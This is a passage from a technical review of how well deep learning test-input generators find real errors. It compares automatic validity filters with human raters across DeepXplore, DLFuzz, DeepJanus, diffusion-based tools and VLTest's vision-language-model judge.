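On SVHN, the evidence against the DLFuzz figure is weak. The raters disagreed about 27 of the 100 images, so the true share of invalid images could be well above 3 in 73. DAIV accepted all 100 images, although it had rejected between 9 and 20 per cent in 2021. Results from one type of filter can evidently vary a good deal with the run and the seeds.

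The average of 42 per cent would also fall, to about 31 per cent, if the raters' 19 and 0 per cent replaced the MNIST figures for DeepXplore and DLFuzz. This assumes the average is a simple mean over the 40 combinations of network and setting. The correction is rough because the raters saw altered 5s made for a single MNIST network. DeepConcolic accounts for 20 of the remaining 31 percentage points, and those raters never saw its images.

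The raters still judged a smaller share of DeepXplore's inputs valid than of DLFuzz's. The shares on MNIST were 81 and 100 per cent, and DeepXplore's was also lower on the other two datasets. So the 2021 study was right that DeepXplore's large changes make some of its inputs invalid, but on MNIST the raters found only about one image in five invalid.

Nobody has recalculated the coverage tables with human verdicts, so the effect on coverage is unknown. Dola and colleagues split coverage by the filter's verdicts, and Riccio and Tonella did not measure it. On LeNet-1, removing the tests the filter rejected cut DeepXplore's KMNC from 58.8 to 11.3 per cent. Removing only one test in five should cut it much less.

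If each test lands in a random section of every neuron's range, removing 19 per cent of DeepXplore's tests would leave it with a KMNC of roughly 50 to 55 per cent on the four MNIST networks. DLFuzz would lose no tests and stay between 47.5 and 56.4 per cent. The two would be nearly tied, whereas DLFuzz led by at least 28 percentage points on every network after filtering.

### What filters are still good for

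The strongest practical argument for filters is that human rating takes too much labor. Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to judge 1,080 images. At the same rate, judging all 1.5 million of FuzzInsight's failures would take more than 300,000 people. A tester can estimate the share of invalid images by showing people a small sample, but retraining a network on the failures requires a verdict on each one. Human rating is also impractical during a search that checks images as it creates them. On LeNet-1, the VAE-guided version of DeepXplore made 882 such checks.

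Filter verdicts are also easier to repeat than human ones. Another team can run the same trained filter with the same threshold and random draws and get the same verdicts. Other raters might have judged the SVHN inputs rather differently. Repeatability helps when tracking one tool over time, but it does not make the verdicts correct, and replacing the VAE with PixelCNN++ changed the filter's verdicts drastically.

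A filter can also check whether the training data contained anything like a given input, which human raters cannot do. SVHN has no black-and-white outlines, so it was reasonable for both filters to flag DeepJanus's images. A developer could respond by collecting such images or by making the deployed system refuse them. But the flags are not evidence that people cannot read the images. On ImageNet, the filters did poorly even at detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a VAE that reconstructs unfamiliar faces well is unlikely to flag them.

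Some researchers have returned to human raters to judge test generators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* recruited 364 raters instead of using filters, because filters only compare inputs with the training distribution and don't check whether an input has lost its label. Riccio and Tonella would rather improve the filters by training them on images with imperceptible noise and adding information from people about what images mean.

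Combining a filter with human raters can reduce the labelling. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* describes a program that sends people only the images it classifies with low confidence. On the power-grid photographs, it reached 96 per cent accuracy with people labelling 19.5 per cent of the images, and 99 per cent accuracy with 43 per cent labelled. On the altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8 per cent to reach 96 per cent accuracy and 82.1 per cent to reach 99 per cent.

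## Human checks of search-based and generative tools, from DeepJanus to diffusion models

The share of a tool's failures that are invalid depends partly on the network under test. Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus, which moves the control points of a drawn digit, in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. They ran it on a good and a poor version of the same MNIST classifier and asked people to read the digits that each version misclassified. People failed to see the seed's digit in 23 per cent of the good version's failures and 9 per cent of the poor version's.

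### Twenty raters and two classifiers

Both versions had the same design and learned from the same 60,000 images. Riccio and Tonella made one worse by lowering its learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the network.

DeepJanus returns pairs of similar digits, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies. For each classifier, the human study used 90 misclassified images from these pairs, nine for each digit from 0 to 9. To include both mild and severe distortions, Riccio and Tonella sorted the images by their distance from the same digit in a font that resembles handwriting, divided them into nine groups and drew one image per digit from each group. Each of 20 raters saw nine of the 180 images and an attention check, so only one person judged each image. The rater chose a digit from 0 to 9 and rated their confidence from −2 (not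 at all confident) to 2 (very confident).

| | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test digits | 99.11% | 84.34% |
| Failures that raters read as the seed's digit | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Failures that raters read as another digit | 21 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Average confidence when the rater saw the seed's digit | 0.46 | 1.52 |

If the quality of the classifier made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

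The paper calls the images in the third row invalid, but the survey offered no option for an unreadable image. Someone looking at a scribble had to pick a digit, and the image counted as valid if they happened to guess right. A 5 that had become a clear 6 counted as invalid. The second row is therefore closest to what Riccio and Tonella later called true misclassifications, which made up about 93 per cent of DeepJanus's MNIST failures in their study of five generators.

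Guesses probably raised the number of valid images more among the good classifier's failures. The 69 valid images there were labelled with an average confidence about midway between "borderline" and "quite confident", so some would not count as valid if the definition required a confident label.

A second survey avoided the forced guess by showing two people pairs of digits, one from each classifier's failures, and asking which digit was easier to recognise. Both chose the poor classifier's digit in 77 per cent of the pairs and the good classifier's in 4 per cent. They disagreed on the rest.

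### Why a better classifier leaves worse failures

DeepJanus starts from digits that the classifier labels correctly and changes them until the classifier mislabels them. If small changes cause mistakes, the search finds them while the digits are still legible. If the classifier still labels slightly distorted digits correctly, the search has to try larger distortions, which make more digits illegible.

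In this invented example, a tool finds 100 failures, one per seed, on each of two classifiers. People still see the seed's digit in all of the images with a small change, 90 per cent of those with a medium change and half of those with a large change.

| Change needed to cause a failure | Poor classifier: failures | Of these, digit lost | Good classifier: failures | Of these, digit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
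| Small | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| Large | 10 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 100 | 24 |

The tool, the raters and the number of reported failures are the same for both classifiers, but the share of lost digits triples. The real effect may be stronger, because the example assumes that both classifiers fail on equally legible images after a change of a given size. A good classifier is more likely to fail on images that people also find hard.

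Riccio and Tonella measured how far the failures were from the font's 5 in ten search runs that started from 5s. The average distance was 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the poor one. The difference is statistically significant but under 3 per cent, probably because most of the distance is the ordinary difference between handwriting and a font. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, showed no significant difference between the two classifiers. Its failures stayed closer to the font's 5 with both classifiers, so the effect may be limited to tools that can make large changes.

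The same pattern appeared, more strongly, in a driving simulator, where DeepJanus bent a road until a self-driving car left its lane. Instead of using raters, Riccio and Tonella checked the roads against American highway guidelines, which recommend a bend radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. When they trained the steering network on a single wavy road, 56 of the 229 failing roads met this standard. When they trained it on 30 varied roads, only one of 142 did, and its radius exceeded the minimum by about four inches.

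A developer looking for real errors would have discarded 141 of those 142 roads. Riccio and Tonella regard the result as good news about the car, since it left its lane almost only on invalid roads. The share of invalid inputs can therefore be high because the tool does little to avoid them or because the network has few real errors left to find. This makes it risky to compare tools using shares from studies that tested different networks.

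### One search, three kinds of generative network

The study of five generators compared tools that differed in their search methods as well as their image models. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used the same search with three kinds of generative network:

- a VAE;
- a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that another network cannot tell from real ones;
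- a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each model produced 100 starting images per task, and the search used only those the classifier labelled correctly. The VAEs rebuilt real test images, while the GANs and diffusion models made new ones from a class label or a written prompt. The search kept 25 latent vectors at a time, combined and changed those closest to causing a misclassification, and stopped when one occurred or after 250 rounds. It ran once with small changes and once with changes ten times as large.

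These runs produced 1,819 failures, and two of the 364 raters judged each one. The table adds up the published counts over all tasks and both step sizes. A failure counts as confirmed if both raters found it valid and it kept its label.

| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 351 | 694 | 774 |
| Share valid | 61% | 65% | 66% |
| Share of valid images that kept the label | 54% | 44% | 62% |
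| Confirmed failures | 116 | 202 | 316 |
| Time to make one image | 0.3–12 milliseconds | 0.7–21 milliseconds | 1.0–1.9 seconds |

Overall, raters confirmed 35 per cent of the reported failures. The three models are nearly equal in validity but vary considerably in how often they keep the label.

The paper says it excluded images on which the raters disagreed, but its percentages include them in the denominator. For example, it reports that 40 per cent of the diffusion model's MNIST failures with large changes were valid, which is 35 of all 87. The other 60 per cent includes disputed images as well as invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella's percentages for the five generators leave disputed images out, so their method would give a higher percentage for the same set of answers.

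### Reported and confirmed failures in different orders

The results differ greatly between tasks, which the totals don't show. For the larger changes, each cell below gives the number of reported failures, the number valid and the number confirmed, in that order.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
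| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

On SVHN, the diffusion model falls from first place to last, with only four of its 95 failures confirmed. On pizzas it overtakes the GAN, and on MNIST the GAN overtakes the VAE. On CIFAR-10 the diffusion model was already ahead, but its lead over the GAN grows from 87 against 69 to 37 against 5. (The text of the paper gives this last advantage as up to 32 times, but the counts in its table make it about seven times.)

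With the smaller changes, the leader changes only on pizzas, where the diffusion model again overtakes the GAN. On MNIST, the diffusion model's large lead almost disappears because raters confirmed only six of its 44 reported failures, compared with five of the GAN's eight.

The number of reported failures was a particularly poor measure with the larger changes. Whichever model made the images, the search produced a misclassified image from at least 97 per cent of the usable seeds, so the count mostly reflects how many starting images the classifier recognised. The VAE has only 14 teddy bear failures because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 rebuilt photographs.

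The paper concludes that larger changes speed up the search without clearly harming validity or labels. This is roughly true of the totals, where the confirmed share fell only from 38 to 33 per cent, but not of every task. On SVHN, larger changes raised the diffusion model's reported failures from 66 to 95 and cut its confirmed failures from 15 to 4.

The classifier's quality may also have affected these results, as it did for DeepJanus. The ImageNet classifier was the weakest, with 75 per cent accuracy, and about nine in ten of its failures were valid. But ImageNet pictures are also much larger and easier to see. The SVHN classifier was less accurate than the MNIST one, yet only 35 per cent of its failures were valid, the lowest share, compared with 60 per cent for MNIST.

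### The price of a confirmed failure

Diffusion models are slow because they make each image in many steps. On CIFAR-10 with the larger changes, the search took an average of 14 rounds per seed with the diffusion model and 26 with the GAN. At the published speeds, this comes to nearly half an hour of image generation per confirmed failure for the diffusion model and about 15 seconds for the GAN.

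A developer with a GAN could therefore start from many more seeds and find more real errors in the same time. But raters would have to check about 14 of the GAN's failures to find one real error, compared with two or three of the diffusion model's. The better choice depends on whether the developer is short of computing time or of raters.

The benchmark lists 15 days of training for the ImageNet GAN but only 30 minutes for the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could already generate images of many subjects and needed only brief fine-tuning on the two classes.

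### Pulling unusual images back

Merabishvili and colleagues tested the effect of pulling latent vectors towards the average latent vector on images from a GAN. This is usually called truncation, and a lower setting makes the pull stronger.

The MNIST results, 44 per cent confirmed without truncation and 80 per cent with truncation at 0.6, come from two assessors. They were told the intended class and answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of it, so their answers cover both validity and label preservation. They settled disagreements by discussion. With 25 images per setting, the true rates could plausibly lie between 24 and 65 per cent without truncation and between 59 and 93 per cent at 0.6. The 0.6 setting was also the best of five, so its result looks somewhat better than it would on a new sample.

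An adaptive policy set the amount of truncation for each seed. Many seeds fail an automatic screen because the classifier's confidence in the image is too low. The policy increased the truncation in small steps until the image passed, instead of discarding the seed.

| MNIST setting | Seeds used | Failures shown to the assessors | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 25 | 11 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 455 | 25 | 20 |
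| Adaptive | 161 | 25 | 15 |

The adaptive policy needed 11 seeds per confirmed failure, compared with 23 at the fixed setting, and 12 of its 15 confirmed failures came from rescued seeds. This saves computing time. Merabishvili and colleagues describe it as a saving in human effort, but the assessors looked at 25 images either way, and the fixed setting gave them more confirmed failures.

How much the adaptive policy helps also depends on the images. On FashionMNIST, the policy reached 22 confirmed failures from 169 seeds, compared with 23 from 431 without truncation. On CIFAR-10, it barely helped, reaching 13 confirmed failures from 255 seeds, compared with 13 from 275 without truncation.

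### When the tool is looking for ambiguity

The truncation study used Mimicry, a generator that mixes the latent vectors of two classes to find images between them. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry and compared it with Sinvad and DeepJanus on five datasets. For each dataset, about 20 attentive raters looked at ten images per tool and ticked every class they recognised.

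Each cell shows the share of answers in which raters saw any of the classes, then the share in which they saw the seed's class.

| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% / 46% | 79% / 36% | 83% / 69% |
| FashionMNIST | 94% / 42% | 76% / 27% | 82% / 27% |
| SVHN | 87% / 24% | 67% / 13% | 79% / 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% / 47% | 59% / 26% | – |
| ImageNet | 71% / 19% | 71% / 24% | – |

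Not all of these images were failures. The tools searched for inputs for which the classifier gives two classes nearly equal probability, and the classifier may still have classified some of them correctly.

Mimicry's label figures are low partly because it works as intended. On MNIST, raters saw the seed's digit in 46 per cent of answers and the rival digit in 42 per cent. The averages do not show whether each image was ambiguous or whether some had clearly changed and others had not.

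ImageNet was hard for the raters as well as the tools. The ten classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which non-experts could easily confuse. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* suggests using language models as additional judges for such images.

Another response is to leave ImageNet out, as *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) did because telling apart dog breeds and types of flower would have taken raters too much time and effort. Its raters scored and ranked altered images of ten MNIST digits and ten CIFAR-10 objects for realism. On MNIST, they ranked the study's own tool first when it made its smallest changes. The ranking does not measure what share of the reported failures were real errors.

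### A tie that human raters broke

Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry and the benchmark's diffusion tool with their own tool, HyNeA. HyNeA attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts this network separately for each picture. The adjustment pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer and penalises changes to the original picture.

| ImageNet result | HyNeA | Benchmark's diffusion tool | Mimicry |
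|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that changed the classifier's answer | 100% | 100% | 82–95% |
| Raters still saw the original class | 79% | 46% | 29% |
| Raters were unsure | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Average time per test | 64–98 seconds | 190–213 seconds | 109–121 seconds |
| Pictures rated | 20 | 4 | 20 |

By the usual measure, HyNeA and the benchmark's diffusion tool tie at 100 per cent. The raters' judgements of the two differed clearly, but the survey included only four pictures from the benchmark's tool, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. In the benchmark itself, raters confirmed 68 per cent of the diffusion model's failures on those two classes when the changes were larger, and 66 per cent when they were smaller. HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is more convincing because it is based on 20 pictures from each tool.

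The 20 people who passed the attention check agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34. Kappa was almost the same for SVHN in the study of five generators, although ImageNet pictures are much sharper than SVHN's pictures of house numbers.

Weissl and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute for the realism ratings. They ran HyNeA at nine learning rates and compared people's scores with FID, the naturalness score. The order of the settings was nearly the same on both measures (rank correlation 0.82), so FID could help a developer tune this tool.

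### Valid tests, less valid failures

*DILLEMA* (2025), which alters images using language and diffusion models, gives separate figures for all tests and for failures, unlike DeepHunter's single ratio. People found that 299 of 300 randomly sampled altered images kept their label, but that only 82.7 per cent of the images a ResNet18 classifier got wrong were valid.

If one test in 300 is invalid and 17 per cent of the failures are invalid, then failures make up at most about 2 per cent of the tests. The true limit could be several times higher, because the sample contained only one invalid image. The raters may also have judged the failures more strictly.

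The same study checked 100 altered driving scenes. The raters still found the road in 98.9 per cent of the scenes counted, every vehicle, and 84.6 per cent of the pedestrians. The pedestrian figure is only 11 of 13, after *DILLEMA* excluded two scenes on which the raters disagreed. But a missing pedestrian matters more than most lost labels, because the test can then report a failure when a car correctly drives through an empty crossing.

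### A vision-language model as the rater

A vision-language model takes a picture and text and returns an answer, so researchers can ask it the questions that people answered in earlier studies. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) used one in *VLTest* to judge failures in tests of eight other vision-language models, among them GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were matching pictures to captions, deciding whether a statement about two pictures is true, and answering questions about a picture.

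An edit can change the correct label even more easily in these tasks than in plain classification, because the label depends on how the picture and the text relate. Rewording a question may change its meaning, and editing the picture may make a true statement false. Two edits that are harmless separately can also change the answer when combined.

The judge first sees the original input with its correct answer and decides whether the altered input still has that answer. It then looks at the tested model's output and decides whether that output is wrong. Hiding the output until the second step keeps it from influencing the judgment about the input.

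The judge also checks each seed picture after a generative network has compressed and rebuilt it. If the rebuilt picture no longer matches the original label, VLTest drops the seed. This catches label changes that happen before the search begins. Such changes may have caused some of Sinvad's lost labels on SVHN.

The judge confirmed 81.7 per cent of VLTest's candidate failures. People who labelled a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on 88.8 to 94.6 per cent of them. These figures suggest that roughly three quarters of the candidates were real failures that the judge confirmed. For the other tools in the comparison, agreement fell as low as 80 per cent. Duan and colleagues counted only confirmed failures when comparing the tools. By that count, VLTest found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many as Sinvad and TextFooler, a tool that alters text.

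Some failures appeared only when VLTest altered both the picture and the text. Such a failure can be attributed to the combination only if the judge also confirms that the model handles each alteration correctly on its own. The judge rejected 22.5 per cent of these candidates, mostly because the input with both alterations failed the check. The single alterations accounted for only 2.8 percentage points.

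High agreement on confirmed failures is weaker evidence than it looks, like DAIV's agreement with the raters. The judge's value also depends on how many of the rejected candidates were real failures, and Duan and colleagues measured agreement only on the confirmed ones. The judge could make the same mistake as the model it is judging, accept the wrong answer and so reject a real failure. People would have to label some of the rejected 18 per cent to find such cases.
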